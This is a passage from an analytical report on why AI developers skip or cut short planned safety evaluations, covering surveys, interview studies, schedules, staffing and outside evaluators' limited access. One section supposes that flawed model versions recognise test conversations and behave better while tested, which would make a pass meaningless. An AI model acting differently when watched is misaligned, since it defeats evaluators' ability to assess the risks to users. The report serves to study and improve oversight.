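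Some scorers also send questionnaires to the companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, grades developers in a regular index, and Fortune (2025) reported that five of eight companies had answered its survey for the December 2025 edition. The institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) included the answer options "prefer not to answer" and "non-public policy exists". OpenAI linked to a public policy, but not every company did. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) again includes a company survey. The answers can fill gaps in the public record, but they are self-reported.

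In an incident review, investigators work backwards from a harm to the decisions that preceded it. If they have dated messages and test logs, they can establish whether a manager knew about a missing test before approving a release. According to Deng and colleagues, AI developers have no equivalent of the structured reviews common in other safety-critical industries. Even good reviews cover a skewed sample, because they start with things that went wrong. If 30 teams skipped a test and one product caused harm, an investigator might blame the omission without learning that the other 29 teams skipped the same test and caused no harm. The omission may still have been reckless, but to find out why teams skip tests, the investigator would also need to study some of the uneventful launches.

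Leaked messages have a major advantage over interviews because their writers did not yet know how events would turn out. However, the person who leaks them chooses which to pass on, and may leave out a calm reply to a furious message about a deadline. Some insider testimony also reaches the public second-hand. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, described the worries of laboratory staff partly through someone who co-wrote a government-commissioned report. Second-hand reporting can protect employees, but readers cannot tell how many shared a particular worry or exactly what they had seen.

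Public whistleblower cases are also skewed toward complaints that had some effect. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit, looked at six cases in which the whistleblower's identity is known and found that some change at the company followed in every one. It cautions that its findings apply only to publicly known cases. People who complained, achieved nothing and left quietly would rarely appear among them, so researchers cannot conclude from these six that speaking up usually works.

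Controlled experiments give the strongest evidence about causes. Suppose a company randomly splits 40 teams into two equal groups, gives one group the final model three weeks before launch and the other one week before, and counts the tests each group completes. Differences in skill or conscientiousness would be unlikely to explain a large gap, because the groups were chosen at random. But few companies have 40 comparable teams. An experiment with volunteers on an invented task would be cheaper, but it would leave out the bonuses and launch dates that may matter most.

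### Questionnaires about capability, motivation and climate

A standard questionnaire could help if many teams answered it and researchers had checked that it measured what it was meant to. There appears to be no published COM-B questionnaire or safety-climate scale designed for people who run safety evaluations of AI models. (Safety climate is employees' shared sense of how much their workplace values safety in practice.) Researchers have built several instruments for related purposes.

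*DASP* (2022) used COM-B to study why software developers fail to adopt security practices, a question close to this report's. It replaced the model's physical capability component, which matters little in programming, with technical and non-technical skills. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) applied COM-B to interviews about how workers learn to use generative AI, so its subjects were users rather than developers.

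Researchers can also adapt a general six-item COM-B questionnaire to different behaviours. In *Evaluating the effect of the SMART intervention*, a trial protocol, people with breast cancer use it to rate their capability, opportunity and motivation to exercise on scales from 1 to 11. The protocol reports reliability coefficients between 0.554 and 0.833, where 1 would be perfect. Researchers could quickly reword the questionnaire to ask about finishing planned evaluations before release, but these reliability figures would not apply to the new version.

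Research in medicine supports that caution. *What drives junior doctors to use clinical practice guidelines?* tested questions based on the Theoretical Domains Framework, the more detailed list of influences related to COM-B. The researchers calculated Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when answers to questions about the same thing agree, and which researchers often want to be at least 0.7. Professional role and identity reached 0.713, but knowledge scored 0.316, skills 0.295 and emotion 0.185. A total "skills" score would therefore have meant very little for these doctors. Statistical analysis of the answers produced groups that differed from the framework's, including confidence, familiarity and time.

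*Determinants of orthopedic physicians' self-reported compliance with surgical site infection prevention* describes a German hospital survey with 18 COM-B questions. The questions about the doctors themselves fell into three groups (capabilities, motivation and planning), but COM-B has no separate component for planning. The survey also relied on doctors to report their own compliance. Doctors who want to appear careful may exaggerate both their motivation and their compliance, which would make the two look related even if neither answer is true.

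*The Development and Validation of a Cross-Industry Safety Climate Measure* offers a scale for measuring safety climate in workplaces generally, and notes continuing confusion about what safety climate is. Two newer instruments measure other things, despite their titles. *Safety First* (2026) asked employees 11 questions about psychological safety, such as whether they felt safe offering half-formed ideas, and also asked whether they used AI tools at work. *Measuring AI Leadership* (2026) is about leaders in organisations built around AI. It analysed 180 candidate questions and kept 108, including three on "costly ethical enforcement". Those three seem relevant to leaders who must decide whether to delay a launch, but a good score would not show that a leader had ever delayed one.

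*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, warns against treating safety culture as something a company can install. Culture makes it easier for a junior employee to object or refuse, but someone still has to do it. Researchers would therefore need to compare the results of even a well-validated safety climate scale with what teams actually tested.

The closest study of developers is probably *From Expectation to Habit* (Voria, Lambiase and colleagues, 2024). Its survey of 181 people with programming knowledge covered fairness toolkits, which are free software for detecting and reducing bias in models. The researchers took their questions from validated instruments for technology adoption, covering expected usefulness, ease of use, social influence, enjoyment, organisational support and habit. They then estimated how strongly each factor predicted people's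 intention to use the toolkits and, for some factors, reported use. Expected usefulness and habit were the main predictors.

The survey invitation mentioned fairness toolkits in its title, and the researchers gave priority to people who already knew the tools well, so the survey provides little evidence about developers who have never heard of them. The finding that habit drives use is also a little circular, because people form a habit by using something. And using a toolkit is different from finishing a planned evaluation, since a developer might open one every week and still skip the bias test due before launch.

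AIWI and Coventry University have designed an anonymous survey of staff at the leading laboratories (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta). It covers the concerns staff could raise, the barriers to raising them and the channels available. The listed topics do not include completed evaluations. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, and AIWI plans to filter out impostors with questions that only insiders could answer. AIWI promises to collect no metadata, but elsewhere says it will monitor "metadata on survey completion" to spot fake responses. This contradiction might deter cautious employees from taking part.

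None of these questionnaires is known to ask which planned safety evaluations a team completed before its last release. Such a question would be easy to write, but respondents would need to remember what their team had planned.

### Twenty planned evaluations

Suppose a company plans 20 evaluations for a new model and fixes the list before testing starts. By the release date, its staff have run 13 as planned and three in shortened form. They postpone another three, which they run in full a month after release, and never run the last one.

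| Outcome | Number | Share of plan |
|---|---|---|
| Completed before release | 13 | 65% |
| Shortened | 3 | 15% |
| Deferred | 3 | 15% |
| Never run | 1 | 5% |

The company could truthfully claim to have completed 65, 80 or 95 per cent of its evaluations. The first figure counts only those completed as planned before release. The second adds those that staff shortened, and the third also adds those that came too late to inform the release decision. None of the figures measures how much the missing test mattered. It might have checked for a trivial formatting fault or for the model's ability to help someone make a weapon.

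An outsider would probably see none of these percentages. On release day, the system card might describe 16 evaluations without mentioning the original 20 or the time spent on each, and a reader could assume that the company had finished everything. If the company adds the three late results a month later, new readers will find 19 evaluations and won't be able to tell from the card that three came after the release decision, unless it includes a dated list of changes. If the company also left out one of the 13 completed tests, readers couldn't distinguish it from the one nobody ran.

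An investigator could calculate the real rate from the dated plan and the test logs, but would need more evidence to explain the seven failures. Suppose the logs for one shortened test show nine days of failed attempts, and messages show the engineers asking colleagues how to set it up. If the engineers had the model and enough computing power throughout, they probably lacked skill. For one of the late tests, the access records might show that testers received the model three days before release, although the plan gave them 15 days. That would suggest they lacked time, however skilled or enthusiastic they were.

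The test that nobody ran might have yet another cause. The same engineers had run it successfully on the previous model, they had access, and the schedule gave them three weeks. The company's task tracker shows that their manager moved them to a new feature on the second day, so they lacked time only because he chose to give them other work. His reasons may appear in meeting notes, in the bonus rules or in his replies to earlier test reports. If not, an interviewer can show him the tracker entry and ask why he made that decision, which is harder to evade than a general question about whether he values safety.

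*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors of leading AI companies examine informal internal analyses and raw evaluation results, and check whether a company looks for hidden weaknesses before they cause an incident. To find out why a test was skipped, auditors would also need the plans, schedules and staffing records, because a skipped test produces no results.

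## Do developers lack the skill to run evaluations, or doubt their value?

Developers may skip a safety evaluation because they don't know how to run it (capability, in COM-B terms) or because they don't think it is worth the effort (motivation). The evidence for a lack of skill is stronger than the evidence for doubt about the value of evaluations. But in some cases that look like a lack of skill, nobody has yet worked out a method that developers could be taught.

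### Slow work with no agreed method

Hazard analysis is a structured attempt to work out how a system could fail and whom the failure could hurt, usually before engineers build it. It is closer to planning a test than to running one. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic interviewed eight people about hazard analysis for half an hour each. Four worked in industry, including a safety lead at a large autonomous-vehicle company, three were consultants, and one taught software engineering for AI. They concluded that organisations outside regulated industries often omit hazard analysis because people see it as very time-consuming and are unsure what good practice is. One interviewee had tried their own new method at a company, which valued the thinking it prompted but found it too complicated for the team's schedule.

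All eight interviewees considered risk important, so doubt about its importance does not seem to explain the omissions they described. But the researchers had approached 37 people and acknowledge that those who agreed to take part were probably already inclined to think about risk. Eight interviews from 2022 or earlier can show that a cause exists, but not how common it is.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, by Deng and colleagues, reviews 161 studies. More than 120 of them report that practitioners lack expertise or training, including some practitioners whose job is responsible AI. Two studies describe mistakes that a short course could correct. In one, from 2022, practitioners tried to remove sex bias from a model by deleting sex from the data. This often fails, because other details can reveal a person's sex, and it makes the remaining bias harder to measure.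 In the other, from 2023, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant.

The low company priority mentioned earlier also appears in more than 120 of the 161 papers, so at least half must report both problems. The two may well be connected, because a company that ranks fairness testing below new features has little reason to pay for training in it, and its engineers will then truthfully say they don't know how to do it.

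### Results that nobody can act on

Teams may be able to run a test but not know what to do with the result. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people between February and May 2025 for *Results-Actionability Gap*. Most built products on top of existing language models, including a medical transcription system and tools for law enforcement. The interviews covered product quality in general, including safety. Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements.

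Sometimes the feedback was too vague to act on. A woman who tried one team's chatbot told them it seemed patronizing. They took her seriously, but they couldn't tell from her comment whether to change the chatbot's tone, its persona or the length of its replies. Precise scores could also be hard to act on. If a tool that answers questions from company documents scores badly for accuracy, the fault may lie in its instructions, its search component, the underlying model or some combination. Developers used to ordinary software expect a failed test to show which part is broken, but a low accuracy score often doesn't show this.

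One interviewee said that when evaluators report problems late in development without offering a solution, colleagues reply, "We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later." The problems then stay in the product. Another said that some teams launch without evaluating at all.

Better-trained staff would probably trace some of these faults, but van der Maden and colleagues doubt that poor practice is the main problem. Twelve of their interviewees began with "vibe checks", trying the system and judging it by feel. The researchers regard this as a necessary adaptation to unpredictable models. That seems right for hard-to-score qualities such as humour, but less convincing for rare and serious failures. A developer who tries 30 prompts has about a 74 per cent chance of missing a fault that appears in one conversation in 100.

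Larger companies have similar trouble. Van der Maden and colleagues cite an earlier study at Microsoft, with 332 survey responses, in which only about 36 per cent of teams had proper evaluation mechanisms. Laboratories that train their own models can change more of the system, but these studies can't show whether that makes results easier to act on or adds to the list of possible causes.

In some areas even experts lack an agreed standard. *Between Rigor and Reality*, the study of people who build safety benchmarks (standard sets of prompts or tasks with a scoring rule), is based on five interviews held between November 2025 and January 2026. One interviewee, who was building a mental health benchmark, needed repeated training sessions and several rounds of labelling because clinicians struggled to agree on what counted as harm. The six clinicians in the chat-assistant example would face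 the same difficulty, since they can't count dangerous replies until they agree on which ones are dangerous.

### Approving of a test and running it

Hardly anyone in the field says that safety evaluation is worthless. In the survey of 51 experts mentioned earlier, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), 98 per cent agreed that leading laboratories should assess risks before deployment, and the same share agreed that they should test for dangerous capabilities. Nobody disagreed with either. Laboratory staff also agreed more strongly with the survey's 50 statements about what laboratories should do, averaging 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics.

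The vice president in our example could sincerely agree that laboratories should assess risks before deployment and still launch on 1 June rather than accept a three-week delay. He might think this assistant is obviously safe, or that 60 conversations count as an assessment. Support was clearly weaker for some statements that went beyond the general principle. About 14 per cent of respondents disagreed that laboratories should treat updates to a model much like new models, which would presumably mean more testing, and about 16 per cent disagreed that laboratories should avoid sudden jumps in capability. They may have had objections other than the extra time or work.

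The survey also measured individuals' opinions, but organisations make launch decisions. An engineer can strongly agree that the company should test and still have no say in the launch date.

According to Deng and colleagues, surveys from 2024 and 2025 found that practitioners gave fairness and transparency lower priority than reliability and safety, while surveys from 2022 and 2023 found fairness and transparency near the top. The surveys asked different people different questions, so this may not be a real change. Ranking safety against fairness makes people choose between two things they want, but it doesn't make them choose between safety and a launch date. A more useful survey would ask developers how many days of delay they would accept for a particular test, or which planned test they would drop first.

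### Would more information help?

Deng and colleagues report that in studies published between 2019 and 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work until researchers asked. In more recent studies, even practitioners without a specialist role can explain why these matter, but training and organisational support have lagged behind.

Practice has improved too. Earlier studies describe developers finding bias by accident, but since 2023 many practitioners have described established in-house procedures for fairness testing. Informing people may have led to this change. However, practitioners in the United States and Britain often became aware of responsible AI through company policies or public debate, and Europeans often cited the EU's data protection law. In some companies, a rule may therefore have produced both the awareness and the testing.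 An awareness campaign without such a rule might change little beyond what people say in interviews.

Teaching people a method may not be enough either. The software engineering teacher whom Martelaro and colleagues interviewed taught fault tree analysis, which traces a failure back to the combinations of events that could cause it, but saw no evidence that students used it in later work. A consultant described a client that had trouble training its staff in another method. Both accounts are anecdotal, and the students may have taken jobs that left them no time for fault tree analysis.

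Information should help most when someone has the time and authority to run a test but makes a specific mistake, such as deleting the sex variable from a dataset. It should help much less when people already agree that they should test but are short of time or work for an employer that rewards shipping.

### Optimism

A developer might also skip a test because she expects it to find nothing. In a few of the earlier studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, some developers believed their work raised no responsible AI issues. Others underestimate the work involved. One of Martelaro and colleagues' interviewees said that smaller organisations underestimate the engineering needed to put AI into a product, and that people often think about the model's hazards without considering the product around it. In workshops, product managers and user experience designers often underestimated the resources fairness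 testing required.

Researchers have observed optimistic beliefs in AI developers but have not shown that these beliefs are a bias, because a developer who expects no failures may be right. Interviews alone can't show whether the beliefs are accurate. A company could check by asking each team before a test how many failures it expects and how long the work will take, then comparing the answers with what happens. If teams consistently underestimated both, optimism would be a plausible cause of tests getting too little time.

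Developers may test narrowly because they are optimistic or because they can't imagine what else to test, and the two are easy to confuse. Some of the practitioners interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues tested only situations in which everything goes as intended, but they also had difficulty imagining what users would ask.

### Small departures that become normal

In normalisation of deviance, people come to accept a breach of safety practice because they have repeated it without disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each flight that returned safely made the damage seem more acceptable, until those who urged caution had to prove that a launch was unsafe. The engineers and managers who approved the launch believed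 it was safe.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI laboratories are vulnerable to the same process. It cites pressure to release, confidence from earlier launches, departments that don't share what they know, and weak outside oversight.

In the chat-assistant example, the company might first cut the clinicians' test from 400 conversations to 200 for one urgent launch. Nothing bad happens, so the next plan starts at 200. A few launches later, the plan is for 60. The clinicians complete all 60, so nobody calls the test shortened, and anyone comparing planned tests with completed ones would find nothing wrong.

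A series of launches without serious public harm is weak evidence that the shorter test is good enough. If each launch has a one-in-20 chance of causing such harm, a company still has about a 77 per cent chance of completing five launches without any.

Normalisation is well documented in other industries. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found it in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. That it is happening in AI is still an inference. They concede that "consistency is not proof", and that safety researchers' resignations and repeated revisions of safety frameworks could also come from organisations that are learning. They suggest treating rules relaxed after a competitor's move as a sign of normalisation, and changes that follow new safety findings as a sign of learning.

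The closest thing to direct evidence is testimony from former lab employees. Barkett and colleagues say that several describe standards slipping as successive launches caused no visible harm. People who leave a company over safety are not a typical sample of its staff, though they may have seen things that others overlooked. Barkett and colleagues also argue that knowing about a risk does not prevent this drift, which would be another reason to doubt remedies that only inform developers about risks. They admit that this claim is hard to check.

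### Someone else will check

Diffusion of responsibility means that people do less about a problem because they share the duty with others. Unlike normalisation of deviance, it is supported by some direct evidence from technology companies. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), Smith, Luka and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product management, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada. They found that a sense of diffused responsibility discouraged product managers from acting on ethical concerns about generative AI.

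The study is limited evidence about skipped tests, because it covered responsible use in general and included managers who only used a chatbot at work. But it does suggest how a test could be skipped. Earlier research had found that software engineers see product managers as the decision-makers they must convince. The managers in this study saw themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards set by senior leaders, rather than as gatekeepers who make the decision. An engineer could leave the decision about a test to her product manager while he waits for instructions from senior leaders.

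Smith and colleagues found that product managers could take small steps on their own, such as a team review, but needed support from the organisation to run audits, bias tests and red teaming or to delay a product.

Making safety everyone's job may not solve this. One of Martelaro and colleagues' interviewees said that all employees shared responsibility for safety, then mentioned that the team usually left its designer out of hazard discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title." A company could instead name one person who must report whether each planned test was run. A laboratory and its third-party evaluators might need a similar arrangement, since each could assume that the other has covered a risk, though this is speculation.

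### When doubt is reasonable

Some developers are right to doubt a test. A test can inform a decision only if some possible result would change that decision and bad systems tend to produce different results from good ones.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 new versions of the assistant give dangerous advice in 2 per cent of conversations, and the other 80 do so in 0.5 per cent. The clinicians run the full test of 400 conversations on each version, with the original limit of four failures. If the vice president follows the head of safety's advice, the test will stop about 18 of the 20 bad versions and about four of the 80 better ones. If he launches regardless of the results, the test will stop none, and an engineer who expects that could reasonably spend the three weeks on something else.

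Several interviewees described evaluations with no clear consequence. A practitioner in van der Maden and colleagues' study asked coworkers whether they would withdraw the product if its scores were bad, and nobody answered. A benchmark developer in *Between Rigor and Reality* said it was generally unclear what should follow from a good or bad score, and that companies often publicise safety benchmarks as public relations. A consultant told Martelaro and colleagues that some organisations conduct hazard analysis mainly to placate newer staff.

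A test also loses value if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Suppose the 20 bad versions could recognise the clinicians' conversations as a test and gave dangerous advice in only half a per cent of them. The test would catch about one of the 20, so a pass would be almost no evidence of how the assistant treats real users. Leaked questions cause a related problem, because developers may train later models on them. The benchmark developer quoted above considers a prompt valid only until he shares it with anyone, and he gives each dataset he publishes an estimated expiry date.

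These are good reasons to distrust particular tests, but they don't justify running none. By their own account, the industry participants in *Between Rigor and Reality* responded to their doubts by using red teaming, user logs and feedback in their safety evaluations instead of published benchmarks. They also said they needed evaluations for consequential decisions.

The vice president can also remove one reason for doubt by agreeing, before testing begins, on what he will do if the clinicians count more than four failures. OpenAI's leaders reportedly made a similar agreement on a fallback before the GPT-4o tests. If he refuses, his refusal, rather than any fault in the test, gives the engineers good reason to think the test is a waste of their time.

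A company may also avoid a test because it expects the test to find a problem. Martelaro and colleagues report that organisations have been discouraged from looking for hazards in order to avoid culpability, presumably because a company can less easily plead ignorance of a danger that its own staff have written down.

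## How do schedules, staffing and access cut testing short?

Engineers who know how to run a test and expect it to matter still need enough time, enough staff and access to a nearly finished model. In COM-B, these are all forms of opportunity. Testing usually comes last, so it tends to get whatever time and staff are left.

Suppose the company behind the chat assistant gives itself 12 weeks for its next version, eight to build it and four to test it. The testers plan to spend one week setting up, two weeks talking to the assistant, and a final week checking that the engineers' fixes work. The build then takes ten weeks, and the launch date doesn't change.

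| Stage | Plan | After the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Weeks 1–8 | Weeks 1–10 |
| Setting up the test | Week 9 | Week 11 |
| Holding conversations | Weeks 10–11 | Week 12 |
| Repairing and retesting | Week 12 | None |

The build has run 25% over schedule, which has cut the testing period from four weeks to two. Setup takes a week however short the test is, so the testers have one week for test conversations and no time to check that a fix works. If they find a serious fault on the last day, the company must either launch with it or launch late.

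Faults also tend to take more work to fix at that stage. In week 3, the engineers would only have had to remove bad training data. In week 12, they would also have to retrain the model and repeat tests the old version had already passed, while marketing waited to run a campaign it had already paid for. They will be tempted to add a filter that blocks a few phrases instead, because that takes only an afternoon. Sometimes a filter is enough, but it may hide only the examples the testers happened to find.

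Starting tests earlier would only partly help. The testers could set up their tests on an unfinished version in week 5 and catch the worst problems while the engineers can still change the design. But the model may behave differently by week 10, so somebody still has to test the final version. OpenAI faced complaints about this in 2025 for giving testers intermediate versions of its models.

### Red teamers in China

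The most detailed study of late testing is *Organization Matters*, by Ren, Cheon and Li (2025). They interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming on generative AI or worked closely with it. Most worked for technology companies, on products ranging from an online shop to a therapy chatbot. Eleven participants described red teaming that began after developers had built the software, and four described red teaming just before release.

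The teams were mostly small. Of the 13 participants who gave a size, ten put it at ten people or fewer. One red team consisted of four part-time interns. On a government project, six junior red teamers faced a "blue team" of 17 senior engineers. (The blue team defends the system and repairs what the red team breaks.)

One contractor said that by the fifth day of testing his boss had "subtly hinted that we needed to let the blue team win" to avoid trouble later. Another contractor tested AI software for weather prediction. His team paused the sensors linked to the system and produced fake disaster reports. Managers at first thought the fake reports might make good social media promotion, but later they were furious and ordered the team to stop. The flaw was in the system's basic design, and the blue team could not fix it.

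Neither contractor blamed a lack of time. Their managers seem to have wanted to avoid a particular result, which two more weeks of testing would have made more likely. Ren and colleagues think the timing was still partly responsible, because the organisation had by then spent so much on a design that it resisted any finding that called for a new one. That is plausible, but they did not measure the cost of late repairs or compare these reactions with how managers respond to early findings.

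An engineer at an e-commerce company said her employer put shareholders first because violations were common and regulators were unlikely to single it out. In her view, the safest company sacrifices its customers' experience. She said her company would avoid being the least compliant on AI safety, "but we'll aim to be the second least." A company with that aim will plan few tests and may well finish all of them, so a longer schedule would probably change little.

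Rules can also narrow a test without shortening it. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would use any of them. A tester can work through the entire list without testing whether the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

Automation is the usual answer to small teams and short schedules, and OpenAI cited it when defending its shorter testing periods. Eleven of the participants had high hopes for automated red teaming but avoided relying on the tools they had, which some called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One contractor made more modest use of AI by having ChatGPT rewrite each piece of misinformation in many versions, which gave his outnumbered team enough material to take the lead in the exercises. The large laboratories may have much better tools than these participants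 did.

More than half of the participants had less than a year's experience of red teaming, so many can't have seen more than a few launches. Five were university researchers. Ren and colleagues recruited participants through social networks and then through those participants' contacts. Some of their totals cover 15 participants instead of 17. The two contractors who described pressure from managers both mentioned weather systems and teams of six, so they may have been describing the same exercise. The study is good evidence that managers sometimes discourage testers from succeeding, but it can't show how often this happens in China, and we can learn even less from it about American laboratories.

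### Other people's timetables

Studies of mostly Western companies describe similar pressure on time and money, largely in fairness and privacy work. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng and colleagues report that the people who do this work often have to keep to timelines and budgets set by model developers or product teams. Participants in two of the studies, from 2024 and 2025, said they had managed only surface-level checks for bias and would have gone deeper with more time. When people argued for work that would cost money or delay a launch, their leaders frequently resisted.

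Many of the studies also describe responsible AI teams as severely understaffed. Companies assign software engineers and data scientists to building models first, which leaves few people able to run technical tests. Designers, user researchers and policy specialists are scarcer still, and their jobs are often insecure. Studies from 2024 and 2025 report more dedicated roles, but still far fewer staff than in model development.

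Outside experts are even harder to fit in. In two recent studies, teams wanted specialists to help evaluate a model but couldn't get them because the timelines didn't match and the budget was too small. The 12-week example therefore looks optimistic. Clinicians have patients and may book their free weeks months ahead. If the assistant arrives two weeks late, they may no longer be available, and the company would then lose the whole test. More time alone wouldn't remove every obstacle. Privacy rules also made it difficult for developers of medical AI to share internal data with clinicians.

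Start-ups have more trouble than large companies making time for safety evaluations. In a 2021 study that Deng and colleagues describe, people in start-ups and small businesses recognised that they should check their models for bias or explain how they worked, but the pressure to survive left little time for either. A start-up with six months of funding left may be unable to afford a four-week test, while a large company usually can, even if its managers don't want to run one.

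Shortages can also wear down the people who care most. Practitioners in several studies said that colleagues had moved to better-resourced projects because they were tired of working without enough time or support. Someone who surveyed the remaining staff at that point might blame low motivation and overlook the shortage of engineers that had caused it.

These accounts are self-reported, but the complaint about surface-level checks is fairly specific and came from practitioners who had at least started the tests.

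### Outside testers

Third-party evaluators have even less control over the schedule. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. City AM reported that testers had made similar complaints about OpenAI in 2025. Axios did not say how many testers had complained or which companies they meant, so its report suggests that short testing periods persisted but does not show that they were typical.

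Limited access to the model also restricts how much testing fits into the available days. According to Axios, researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer caps how many requests they can send. Suppose the connection accepts 60 requests a minute and three teams share it equally. One team plans to run 200 long tasks five times each, and every attempt takes 300 requests. The team needs 300,000 requests, which would take more than ten days of continuous running. In a five-day window, it would finish less than half, however many people it employed.

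Tests are becoming more expensive because larger ones use more computing power and some need costly material. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, which would require models to find serious, unpublished software flaws. He said that building it responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. At those prices, twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. One leading AI company dismissed the concern and told him that its model could find new flaws by itself.

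Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the non-profit evaluator METR, attributed much of this to developers giving access voluntarily. He said evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side", and he saw short windows, limited access and expensive tests as results of that dependence. He is probably right about the first two, since a developer could choose to grant more days or a private connection. But tests that rely on unpublished software flaws would be just as expensive if a law guaranteed access.

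NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also described a lopsided relationship in which evaluators have no uniform rules and may have conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. An evaluator that publicly calls its testing period inadequate risks annoying the company it needs for the next one. Contracts may also discourage complaints. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026) described one that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If a developer treated the length of the testing period as confidential, the public might never learn that it was short.

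Two people told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators working inside the companies could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

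### From a few days to four months

METR's test of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows why extra days of testing are sometimes less useful than they sound. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR had a limited period in March 2026 to test the model. It estimated that the longest tasks the model could complete half the time would take a person at least 16 hours, with a plausible range of 8.5 to 55 hours.

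Only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. Two more weeks with the model would have allowed more attempts at those five, but METR mainly needed more long tasks, which it was still developing. Evaluators have to do much of this development before a model arrives, which is difficult if their funding or attention is tied to the next release.

Testers also disagree about whether the period just before release is the right one to extend. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the developer's own staff may have used it for a long time, and some of the most severe risks could arise during that use. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model,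 which testers cannot learn by questioning the model. Apollo evaluates models and has been moving into this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Its argument is still good, because a developer that extended final testing from one week to two would learn nothing more about what the model had done in the months before.

Some evaluators have recently had much longer for other kinds of work. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, for a report published on 5 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Because of that focus, the 11 weeks are not comparable with a safety test before a launch. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had given METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with its researchers. He also acknowledged that Anthropic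 had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo plans to have six people inside the company for four months, with access to intermediate versions of models, training data and OpenAI's researchers. That is 24 person-months of work, which no team could fit into a few days before a launch. Apollo has also said its reports will list the questions it could not assess. If other evaluators did the same, and added how many days they had, outsiders could judge whether the testing time was adequate without relying on anonymous complaints.

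In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but objected that they would not get the same access as employees, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. The first assessments cover models during training and internal use, so they may not lengthen the testing period before a release.

### Safety debt

When a company cuts a test short, it can make later tests harder. In software engineering, "technical debt" is the future work that programmers create by taking a shortcut. *Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt* (Wallich and Douglas, 2026) extends the idea to AI, defining safety debt as the cost of closing the accumulated gaps between a system's safety approach and the one it needs.

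Suppose the company launches a new version of the assistant every three months. Each version has three new features that nobody has time to test, and after each launch the testers catch up on one of them. After six launches, 12 features remain untested. At two working days each, they would take 24 working days to test, but the four-week testing period for the next version has only 20. The testers would have to ignore either the old features or the new ones.

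A gap in testing can also open without anyone skipping a test, because changes to a product can make old results outdated. The clinicians may have tested long conversations thoroughly last year, when the assistant kept no memory between conversations. If the company has since added memory, a distressed user can pick up on Tuesday where he left off on Monday, and last year's tests don't cover that.

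Wallich and Douglas argue that safety debt is harder to manage than ordinary technical debt because models' capabilities and the settings where people use them change unpredictably. Closing a safety gap may also require solving an open scientific problem, so extra staff may not be enough. Most of the harm falls on people outside the company, and attackers or AI systems themselves may exploit the gaps.

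The comparison with debt is weakest where skipped tests put outsiders at risk. A borrower knows roughly what he owes and has to repay it himself. The company doesn't know whether its 12 untested features are harmless, and if one isn't, it may harm a user rather than the company. A manager therefore has less incentive to test those features than to fix untidy code that slows down his own engineers.

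Wallich and Douglas propose a register of "debt cards" that link each safety claim to its evidence and the decisions that depend on it. A dated register could also supply some of the missing records of which tests a company planned and when it ran them. But the same staff who had no time for the tests would presumably have to fill in the cards, and they might leave out gaps that would embarrass their manager.

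They also argue in their position paper, without measuring it, that safety debt is "accumulating rapidly" in the most advanced systems. Nobody has added up the gaps in testing at any leading laboratory. The claim is believable because new versions and features appear often, but better automated tests could also be closing some gaps faster than before.

### Would teams spend more time on testing if they had it?

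"There was no time" means different things depending on who says it. The clinicians could do nothing about losing half their testing period, but the vice president could have moved the launch by two weeks and chose not to. Under COM-B, the same two weeks would count as a lack of opportunity for the clinicians and, at least in part, as a matter of motivation for the vice president.

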